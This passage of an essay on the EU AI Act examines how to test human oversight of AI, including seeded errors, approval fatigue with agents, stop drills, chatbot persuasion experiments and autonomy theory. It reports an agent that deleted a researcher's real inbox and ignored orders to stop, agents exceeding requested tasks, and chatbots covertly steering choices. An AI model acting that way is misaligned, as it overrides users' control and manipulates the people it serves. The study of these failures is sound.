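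The test itself may make overseers more alert, which is good for the public. But the score measures how well overseers do when they regularly meet planted errors, and they may do worse once the planting stops. An office that plants only illegible payslips should expect its caseworkers to get better at checking payslips, but not necessarily at anything else.

Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms in their airport study, so a screener who suspected every bag would have scored perfectly. To avoid this problem, an office should also plant correct recommendations that look suspicious and count how many its overseers wrongly reject.

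AESIA wants systems to have a "forced error" mode that providers make available only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could become a real one. In its family aid example, the software proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income, and the official has to notice this and enter the right amount. This is sensible for training and for testing before launch, but less reliable for measuring oversight, because people who know they are being tested will probably try harder than they would in ordinary work.

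Airports can safely plant threats in live work because the system reveals each one as soon as the screener responds, and the screener then examines the bag again without it. An office could do something similar with invented claimants, using software to block any decision about them before a letter goes out. The office should not alter the recommendation in a real family's file. Caseworkers, like the screeners, should know that errors are planted but not when.

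### Approving every step of an AI agent

AI agents are harder to test in this way, because one task can involve dozens of steps and a step may be neither right nor wrong by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An agent in the benefits office might read a claimant's medical letter, copy it into a summary and send the summary to an outside contractor. Each step could be routine, but together they would disclose the claimant's illness.

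Many agents ask their user for permission before they act. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell such agents, identify "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability: people get used to the prompts and start approving them without scrutiny.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent is demanding because users must pursue their own goal while judging each step as an expert would, remembering what the agent has done and working out what it might do next. The material also arrives faster than anyone can review it. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slower thinking when an unusual step comes up. This is a position paper based on earlier research, with no experiment of its own. If they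 are right that oversight skills also decline with extended use of automation, an office has to repeat its tests, because last year's good result may no longer hold.

The content of the prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

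*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval directly by having 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They spent 142 seconds on the whole day, about eight seconds per action.

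That result includes a fairly harmless action, an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the actions. About a third of the time, they still let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, read private messages or look at bank transactions.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since 18 decisions are too few to exhaust people. A second group had only ten prompts, because an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the first group. A third group wrote rules for the agent in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they told the agent to ask them first and then approved the actions. People seem to approve whatever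 looks useful without checking whether they requested it. All three groups still reported a high sense of control, so asking overseers whether they feel in control isn't a reliable test of oversight.

Participants had nothing real at stake, and people might guard their own bank accounts more carefully. Yan also recruited extra participants for the third group alone, so that comparison is not fully random.

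Approval rates have the same ambiguity as override rates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A tool that treated repeated approval as a lasting preference could permanently grant a permission that the user kept approving only because they were tired.

### A company that doubled its output

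Software companies already have to review far more AI output than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

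Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

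Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that the lost human review was worthless, because the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the defects may not have come to light yet. A developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to undo the change instead of repairing it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and a growing volume of changes dilutes the reverted share.

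He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written changes attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The study doesn't show that people approve AI code without scrutiny. Review seems to have thinned more because of volume than because of misplaced trust in AI.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The review rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among people who run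 fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

To find out what human review contributes, a company could randomly assign some changes to thorough human review, leave the rest to its usual process, and compare serious defects in the two groups a year later. A benefits office could do the same with low-risk renewals.

### Reviewing by stakes, by sample or afterwards

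If people can't review everything, an organisation has to decide what they will skip. The most obvious choice is to have them review only the high-stakes steps. The *Singapore Consensus* lists related options, including flagging irreversible actions, reviewing an agent's plan before it starts and redirecting it during a task.

Choosing which actions to review by their stakes depends on a person or system judging those stakes correctly. In a technical test separate from the experiment, Yan had an AI model sort 120 software tools by what they could do. A rule meant to block one type of action would have missed 14% of the tools in that category. Reviewing by stakes can also miss harms that build up from harmless-looking steps, like the disclosed medical letter. Reviewing plans can fail because the agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers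 treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

Developers increasingly use AI to help decide what to review first. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to prioritise between changes and 13% to prioritise between pull requests. This saves time, but what the overseer sees then depends on a second system. That system also needs to be tested with seeded errors, to check whether it sends them to a person or places them among the changes that nobody reads.

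Random samples can uncover unexpected faults because they don't depend on anyone predicting where the trouble is. But they leave all other cases unprotected and are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a month, staff check 200 of them at random, and a fault affects 20 of the 10,000. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty task is about one in three.

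Reviewing an action after it happens cannot prevent it, so the value of the review depends on whether the organisation can still undo the action. An organisation can test this by reversing a batch of trial decisions and their effects, and timing how long it takes.

### When nobody could step in

Real-time intervention is infeasible when the harm is complete before a person could notice the problem, understand it and act. The draft European standard has a heading for such cases, and an office can run a drill to find out whether its own system is one. Someone makes the agent misbehave at an unannounced moment in a test copy of the system and times how long a caseworker takes to stop it. If the caseworker takes four minutes and the agent sends 50 letters a minute, 200 letters will have gone out by then.

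The office then has to decide whether it can accept 200 wrong letters. If it can't, faster caseworkers are unlikely to solve the problem. The office could cap the agent's speed, hold every letter in a queue for an hour, or remove the agent's ability to send refusals. Someone also has to check regularly that these limits work.

The drill should also test whether the agent stops. Yan describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. Software does not necessarily enforce an instruction given in ordinary language. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to the mailbox or payment system from outside the agent, instead of sending it another message that it may not follow.

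## What would protecting self-determination require?

A housing benefit office can oversee its software well and still leave claimants with less say over their own lives. Suppose its caseworkers catch nearly every wrong recommendation, and the office then adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions. A woman asks the chatbot whether she should appeal the office's refusal of her claim. It replies that most people in her position decide an appeal isn't worth the stress, and she decides not to appeal.

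No caseworker sees this conversation, and a caseworker would have no recommendation to override, because she made the decision herself. The chatbot might not be a high-risk system, since it arguably resembles the form-filling tool that the Commission places outside the benefits category. Yet it may have reduced her agency, her capacity to form aims and act on them. Whether it did depends on what makes a choice one's own, and philosophers have given different answers.

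### Motives, options and other people

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is the usual starting point. People have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One wishes it had no power over him, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers soon applied the idea to autonomy, arguing that people govern themselves when they endorse the motives they act on.

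On this view, the claimant has lost nothing if she reflects and concludes that peace of mind matters more to her than €80 a month. But the chatbot may have influenced her reflection too. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin therefore required the reflection itself to be independent, so an endorsement produced by hypnosis or manipulation doesn't count. Applying this requirement depends on already knowing what manipulation is.

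Joseph Raz asked for more in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that autonomous people need the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why options matter, he imagined a man who falls into a pit and stays there with enough food to live on. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, and may endorse each decision, but his life is not autonomous. Raz also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her. She is not autonomous either, because all her choices are about survival.

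If an office closes its counter and phone line and then lets claimants choose the chatbot's language, they have roughly the kind of choice that the man in the pit has, because they can decide only trivial things. A tenant two months behind on the rent is somewhat like the woman on the island, whose choices are all taken up with survival.

Feminist philosophers, many of them in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), objected to treating autonomy as something a person has alone. People learn from others how to make their own choices and need others to keep making them. An adviser who tells the claimant that she has a strong case both influences her and supports her autonomy. Some, such as Marina Oshana, go further and hold that autonomy partly consists in a person's standing among others. On this view, someone whom others can overrule at will isn't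 autonomous, even if content. A claimant whose word counts for nothing against a data match would be an example.

### Influence that people don't notice

If some influence supports autonomy, a theory has to explain which kinds undermine it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Persuasion offers reasons that people can weigh, and coercion takes away their options, but both are open. Manipulated people don't know what is influencing them and couldn't easily find out.

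Manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen, for reasons that aren't their own. Because the harm is to the way people decide, Susser and colleagues think it occurs even when the manipulator means well and the person ends up healthier or richer. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, as when it is the only way to save a life.

The chatbot's remark about "most people" would count as manipulation if somebody had designed it to exploit the wish to do what others do. It is harder to classify if the model learned to soothe people from its training text without anyone designing it to. The definition also excludes pressure that people can see but can't resist. Susser and colleagues regard openly making someone feel guilty as a failed attempt at manipulation, whereas other philosophers regard it as actual manipulation.

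### The German census judgment

German law has protected a form of self-determination against data processing since 1983, when West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a planned census. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, people may in principle decide who learns what about them and how others use that information.

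The judges were concerned with how people behave when they can't tell what the authorities know. Someone who expects the state to record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the person. A clear and proportionate law can restrict the right for an overriding public interest. The court accepted most of the census but struck down rules on passing the answers to other authorities.

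Suppose the benefits office added supermarket loyalty-card data to its files without telling claimants. Every decision might still be correct, and nobody would be trying to influence the claimants. But the judges' reasoning would still apply, because a claimant who suspected that the office could see their purchases might stop buying wine.

### What chatbots can talk people into

A shopping experiment suggests how strongly people can be influenced without noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, and the researchers secretly treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer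 than one in four people in that group reported noticing any bias.

When the researchers warned participants and marked the promoted books as "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a small drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer participants (40.7%) chose a promoted book, but the persuasion was even harder to detect.

The experiment also included something close to Frankfurt's test. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they could choose again after learning which books the chatbot had promoted. About a third had kept their book at first. In the persuasion groups, that share fell by around five percentage points, so most of those who had kept a book stood by it. If endorsement is what matters, most of those choices were the readers' own. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot wronged the readers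 it steered whether or not they liked the book. With only a dollar at stake, the result can't settle the dispute, and people may defend a choice simply because they made it.

Chatbots can also get people to act on their political views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes on average. Those whose AI argued for a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. The AI may have helped them do what they already wanted to do, or got them to sign before they had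 thought through their doubts.

Personal data seems to matter less than many people fear. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. For one model, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

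In all these experiments, people had agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

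The hidden version had few openings to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of users still never saw a mention of basic income.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots and politics, but less so about the benefits office. A claimant opens the office's chatbot to talk about her claim, so every conversation is a chance to influence her on that subject. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the eight weeks of stealth persuasion, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

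### Dependence and lost skills

People can also come to depend on a system that isn't designed to persuade them. In a four-week trial published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less. But the participants chose how long to use it, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

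The evidence on skills is stronger. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with a standard one solved 48% more of the practice problems but scored 17% lower once they had to work alone. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this loss. The students were learning a new skill rather than losing an old one, but a claimant who never fills in a form herself may similarly fail to learn how.

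### The two bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, contains two bans that protect people's choices. Point (a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or has that objective, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that breach them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

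The ban in point (a) is in some ways broader than the philosophical definition. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. *Recital 29*, as published by the European Commission, also includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist.

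Requiring significant harm narrows the bans a great deal. The European Commission wants authorities to consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people are, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. A chatbot that cost a thousand claimants €10 each would probably escape the ban, while one that led to a single eviction might not. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm of subverting someone's reasoning from the harm that may follow, and observe that Article 5 depends mainly on the latter. They add that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

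The sponsored books would therefore almost certainly fall outside Article 5. Consumer law is more promising in that case because it doesn't require significant harm. But it covers only traders, and a public benefits office normally isn't one.

The claimant who gave up her appeal may find point (b) easier to use than point (a). The European Commission accepts temporary unemployment and heavy debt as specific economic situations, and point (b) doesn't require proof that she was unable to make an informed decision. She would still have to show that the chatbot exploited her situation, which is difficult if the chatbot discourages rich and poor claimants alike.

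In the guidelines' examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour can fall under the ban if it may cause harm such as suicidal behaviour. An app that is only designed to be more human and engaging falls outside the ban if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Many real apps are presumably between these two. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still breach point (a).

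The recital expressly includes harms that accumulate over time, but the prohibition still requires a manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability. A helpful chatbot that leaves people unable to manage without it does not involve either one, and neither does closing the counter.

### Notice, impact assessments and explanations

The Act's other protections are for people affected by high-risk systems. Notice under Article 26(11) is necessary for the rest, because people can't question software they don't know about, but it changes nothing by itself.

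Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They have to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. An office that did this thoroughly would probably notice the closed counter. However, the office writes the assessment itself, and Article 27 doesn't require it to consult any claimants. It has to send the results to the supervisory authority but doesn't need the authority's approval. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment under Article 27.

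Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 GDPR, this covers decisions that a caseworker makes with the software's help. But it does not give claimants a right to a new decision, so they have to rely mainly on national rules about appeals to get one. It also doesn't help someone who decided not to apply because of the chatbot's answers, since the office never made a decision about them.

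| What happens to the claimant | Who would object | Protection in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot talks her out of an appeal with an invented statistic | Susser and colleagues if the deception is deliberate, Dworkin, Raz | Article 5, if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| The office closes its counter and phone line | Raz, relational accounts | Nothing direct, though an impact assessment may mention it |
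| She happily lets the chatbot do everything and can no longer claim without it | Raz, some relational accounts, but not Frankfurt | None, without manipulation or exploitation |
| The office secretly adds shopping data to her file | The German court | Little, since this is mainly a matter for data protection law |
| She gets a refusal with no reasons | Relational accounts | Article 86, if the system is high-risk |

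### Testing for manipulation

An office can't rely on complaints to find out whether its chatbot manipulates people, because most of the book buyers noticed nothing. Reading transcripts for suspicious phrases isn't enough either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. A test therefore has to measure both. It also has to take place in the setting where people will use the system, because the results differed between topics and countries.

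The benefits office could give 400 volunteers the same invented refusal, one that an experienced adviser would contest. Half would read a plain leaflet about appeals, and half would ask the chatbot. If 60% of the leaflet readers decide to appeal but only 45% of the chatbot users do, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. The office should then repeat the test with a hopeless case. Good advice would increase appeals in the strong case and reduce them in the hopeless one. A chatbot that reduces appeals in both cases is steering people away from them regardless of merit.

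Afterwards, the office can show the volunteers what the chatbot did and let them decide again, as the researchers did with the books. It should also check the chatbot's factual claims, since the most persuasive models in the political experiments tended to be less accurate. These checks would show whether there was something to explain before real claimants lost money, though they would not prove manipulation in the legal sense.

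### A way to claim without the chatbot

A real alternative means that people can reach a human without first having to get past the software, and that they are no worse off for doing so. If the chatbot answers immediately but a counter appointment takes five weeks, and appeals are due within four, the counter is not a real alternative because people who wait for an appointment miss the deadline. The office can check for such disadvantages by comparing waiting times, success rates and the share of people who give up halfway for the chatbot and the counter.

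Keeping a staffed counter as an alternative costs money, and the office probably bought the chatbot to save on those staff. But if one claimant in ten prefers the counter, the office only needs enough people to serve that tenth, plus some reserve for when the software fails. Keeping those staff also preserves the skills the office needs to oversee the system.

### Reasons and a second decision

A reason is useful if the person can act on it. "Your application scored 72" doesn't tell a claimant what she could correct or dispute. "We counted the €400 your sister sent you in March as income" lets her reply that it was a loan and send the agreement. A reason based on something she can't change, such as her age, may still reveal that the decision was unlawful. The explanation must also give the actual reason for the refusal. Software can easily generate a plausible paragraph that has little to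 do with how the office reached its decision, and the claimant would then waste effort appealing against the wrong reason.

The appeal must then be able to change the result. The reviewer needs the power to decide differently, should accept new evidence, and should preferably form a view before seeing the software's score. If a refusal could lead to someone losing their home, the office should also suspend its effects until the review is over, because winning an appeal after an eviction does little to help them.

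A high success rate on appeal does not show that most wrongful refusals are corrected. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims in a month and a careful re-check suggests that 100 of those refusals were wrong. Forty people appeal and 25 of them win. More than 60% of appeals succeed, but three quarters of the wrongful refusals stand. When the office finds that the software misreads family loans, it should therefore reopen every refusal with that fault, including those of people who never complained.

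### The charge of paternalism

The state mostly leaves adults alone when they take bad advice from friends, get attached to soap operas or forget how to read maps. If a lonely man would rather spend his evenings with a companion app than at a club, it isn't obvious that anyone should stop him.

This objection is weak against rules on manipulation. A paternalist overrides or bypasses people's judgement for their own good, and so does a well-meaning manipulator. Yet under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. For autonomy, it would matter more whether the smokers had agreed to the techniques. The Commission does rely on informed consent in another example, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach languages.

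Dependence is a harder case because the man with the companion app may resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who has the desires he wants to have. Raz and some relational philosophers can judge that a person lacks autonomy even if he likes his life, and a government could use such a theory to justify a great deal of interference. But it doesn't have to, since a human contact, an explanation and an appeal all give people more options, which they are free to ignore. A claimant who delegates every form to the chatbot still exercises her autonomy as long as she can check and correct the forms and go back to filling them in herself.

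A ban is different because it removes an option that some people may want. This is the best argument for keeping the threshold of significant harm in Article 5, even though it leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. For less serious cases, people who dislike paternalism usually prefer to inform users and let them choose. The book experiment challenges this approach, since more than half of the participants picked a sponsored book despite the labels and the warning, though some of them may not have minded. But the office can also restrict its chatbot instead of the claimant, for example by preventing it from advising anyone against an appeal. She can still decide that an appeal isn't worth the stress.

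## Why can a legal text not define these terms fully?

The EU's legislators could have defined human oversight in one sentence, for example as "the monitoring of an AI system in use, and intervention in it, by people assigned to that task". A court could work with that definition. But it leaves open how well people must oversee the system, so a benefits office couldn't use it to decide whether two minutes per file is enough. A statute can settle such questions in advance for some cases but not for all, and legislators chose to leave several of the gaps in the AI Act.

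The legislators made one such choice about human agency. In June 2023, the European Parliament wanted all operators of AI systems, high-risk or not, to make their best efforts to follow six general principles. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) summarises one of them, "human agency and oversight", in nearly the same words as Recital 27, which is not binding. The legislators could therefore have kept a binding version but did not. Parliament's text did not define agency either, so they gave up less than it seems.

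### Vehicles in the park

General words have clear cases, but in borderline cases somebody has to decide whether they apply. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart calls this the "open texture" of law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that gives the classic account of the limits of legal language. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also consist of general words.

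Hart also argues that nobody should want a rule that decides everything in advance. Legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in the unforeseen ones. A town that bans vehicles to keep the peace and quiet has not yet weighed that peace against a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. If it defines "vehicle" too rigidly, it decides "in the dark" whether to ban the toy.

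The word "effectively" in Article 14 also has clear and borderline cases. An overseer whose override button doesn't work is clearly not overseeing effectively. A caseworker who spots the obvious errors in two minutes, but has no time to read the file, is a borderline case. The legislators probably never decided whether preventing a few bad refusals a week would be enough.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the ban covers it seems to depend on what the ban is for. An override button that nobody has time to press raises a similar problem, because it would pass an inspection that checks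 only whether a button exists. Article 14(2) helps by stating that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks.

Open texture leaves doubt about borderline cases in every statute, yet legislators still define terms. It does not explain why the Act gives no examples of clear cases. Hart points out that even a very general standard has indisputable cases. For example, a rate that holds the public to ransom for a vital service cannot be a "fair rate". Despite open texture, the Act could have stated, for instance, that oversight is never effective if the overseer cannot see the information behind an output.

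### What a precise rule costs

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. He calls a law a rule if legislators give it content before people act, and a standard if a court or regulator does so afterwards. A list of banned chemicals is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous substances" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because everyone who follows or applies them must work out what they mean.

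A rule therefore tends to be worth its cost when many people face the same question. Suppose a study to establish proper review times for housing benefit would cost €2 million. If 1,000 offices would otherwise spend €20,000 each working out an answer, the study saves €18 million. If only three hospitals use a specialised system, they would spend €60,000 between them, so a similar study would cost far more than it saved.

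On this reasoning, the EU should write precise rules for common uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring, but the calculation leaves out mistakes, and all 1,000 offices would follow a wrong rule. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues argue in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that many of the Act's terms lack detail because researchers are still developing sound models of how people interact with AI. The experiments on overseers support this view, because people caught far more errors in some than in others and nobody can yet say exactly why. It is reasonable to leave a number out of a statute for this reason, but only until better evidence is available.

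Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also points out that a judge applying a standard does not necessarily consider everything relevant, contrary to a common assumption. In an ordinary dispute with little money at stake, nobody commissions expert studies and the court looks at only a few factors. A detailed tax code distinguishes between more situations than a jury would if asked what tax was appropriate. A claimant therefore can't count on the word "effectively" to get her a subtle examination of how the office handled her file.

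### Different uses and new technology

A review time that suits a credit score would be useless for an insulin pump, where a doctor may have to respond to an alarm at once. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, expects approaches to vary with the type of system and with people's views of what oversight means. No single number would therefore suit all high-risk systems, but a law could still set a different number for each use. The Act already lists its high-risk uses in an annex, and another annex could have set requirements for each. EU aviation law does something similar by setting a time limit for baggage screeners.

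The argument from technical change is better, but it covers less than its supporters tend to assume. Calero Valdez and colleagues say the Act's wording is "deliberately abstract" so that it stays flexible, applies broadly, adapts to change and leaves no loopholes. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a rule requiring a person to approve every output would have suited software that produces one score per claim. The same rule would be unworkable for an AI agent that takes dozens of steps per task.

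The risk of going out of date is a good reason not to prescribe particular screens or methods of explanation, but it doesn't justify leaving out the overseer's working conditions. Caseworkers still need about as long to read a payslip as they did in 2021. They are also as afraid of their managers as they were then, so a ban on punishing people for overriding the software would not have gone out of date.

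### Quotas and agreed words

Any number in a law gives people a reason to hit it. Suppose the Act required overseers to override at least 3% of recommendations to show that they were paying attention. An office with 10,000 recommendations a month, 500 of them wrong, would need 300 overrides. If its caseworkers were too busy to look for the errors and picked files at random, they would fix about 15 wrong recommendations and overturn about 285 right ones. The office would comply with the requirement but end the month with about 770 errors instead of 500.

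Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. It is most serious for measures that an organisation can satisfy without catching any errors, such as override rates and minutes on screen. A vague duty doesn't prevent box-ticking either, because an office can always write an "Effective Oversight Policy" and treat the document as proof of compliance.

People can also agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. A minister who wants cheaper administration and a member of parliament who cares about dignity can both vote for "effective" oversight, each expecting a different result. The disagreement over "human agency" is more fundamental. Frankfurt's and Raz's accounts, for instance, imply opposite answers about whether a claimant has agency if she happily lets a chatbot handle all her forms and can no longer claim without it.

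A statute could adopt either account without much drafting difficulty. But that would require a majority for one side, and seeking one might have delayed the whole Act or prevented it from passing. The obstacle is therefore political, although it looks linguistic. Leaving the word undefined can be a sensible compromise, but whoever handles the first real case then has to take a side in the same disagreement.

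### Essential requirements since 1985

The EU also habitually leaves detail out of its laws. It used to harmonise product rules by writing specific technical requirements product by product, which was very slow. The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) introduced a method in which the law sets only the "essential requirements" that products must meet and standards bodies write the technical specifications.

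Those standards remain voluntary. If a manufacturer follows them, authorities must presume that its product meets the essential requirements. If it doesn't, it has to prove that the product conforms. Governments remain responsible for safety and can challenge a standard they consider inadequate. The AI Act adapts this technique to high-risk systems. EU product law rarely puts figures such as minutes or error rates in legal provisions like Article 14.

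But the 1985 resolution also sets a minimum level of precision for the legal text. Legislators should word the essential requirements "precisely enough" to create obligations that authorities can enforce. Certification bodies should be able to certify products against them "straight away", even without standards. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards for Safety* concludes that the requirements "are intended to stand alone".

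Article 14 only partly meets this condition. A certifier could confirm without any standard that the benefits software has a working override and can stop safely. But to certify that caseworkers can "properly understand" the software's limitations, the certifier would have to invent a test, and other certifiers would invent different ones.

The resolution allows the degree of detail to depend on the subject, and it doesn't constrain a later regulation because it offers guidance for product safety directives. Still, the EU gave missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If those rules could be applied without standards, late standards would have inconvenienced companies but hardly justified a delay.

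### A more specific law for delivery riders

The strongest evidence that the AI Act could have been more precise is the European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, from the same year. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It has separate articles on human oversight and human review.

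| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Competence, training, authority and "necessary support" | Competence, training and authority, including to override, plus "sufficient human resources" |
| Protection of overseers | None stated | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing the job |
| Checking the effects on people | Impact assessment before first use, for some deployers | Evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives |
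| Decisions that need a human | Acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account, and anything equally harmful |
| Reasons | An explanation, with no deadline | For serious decisions, written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
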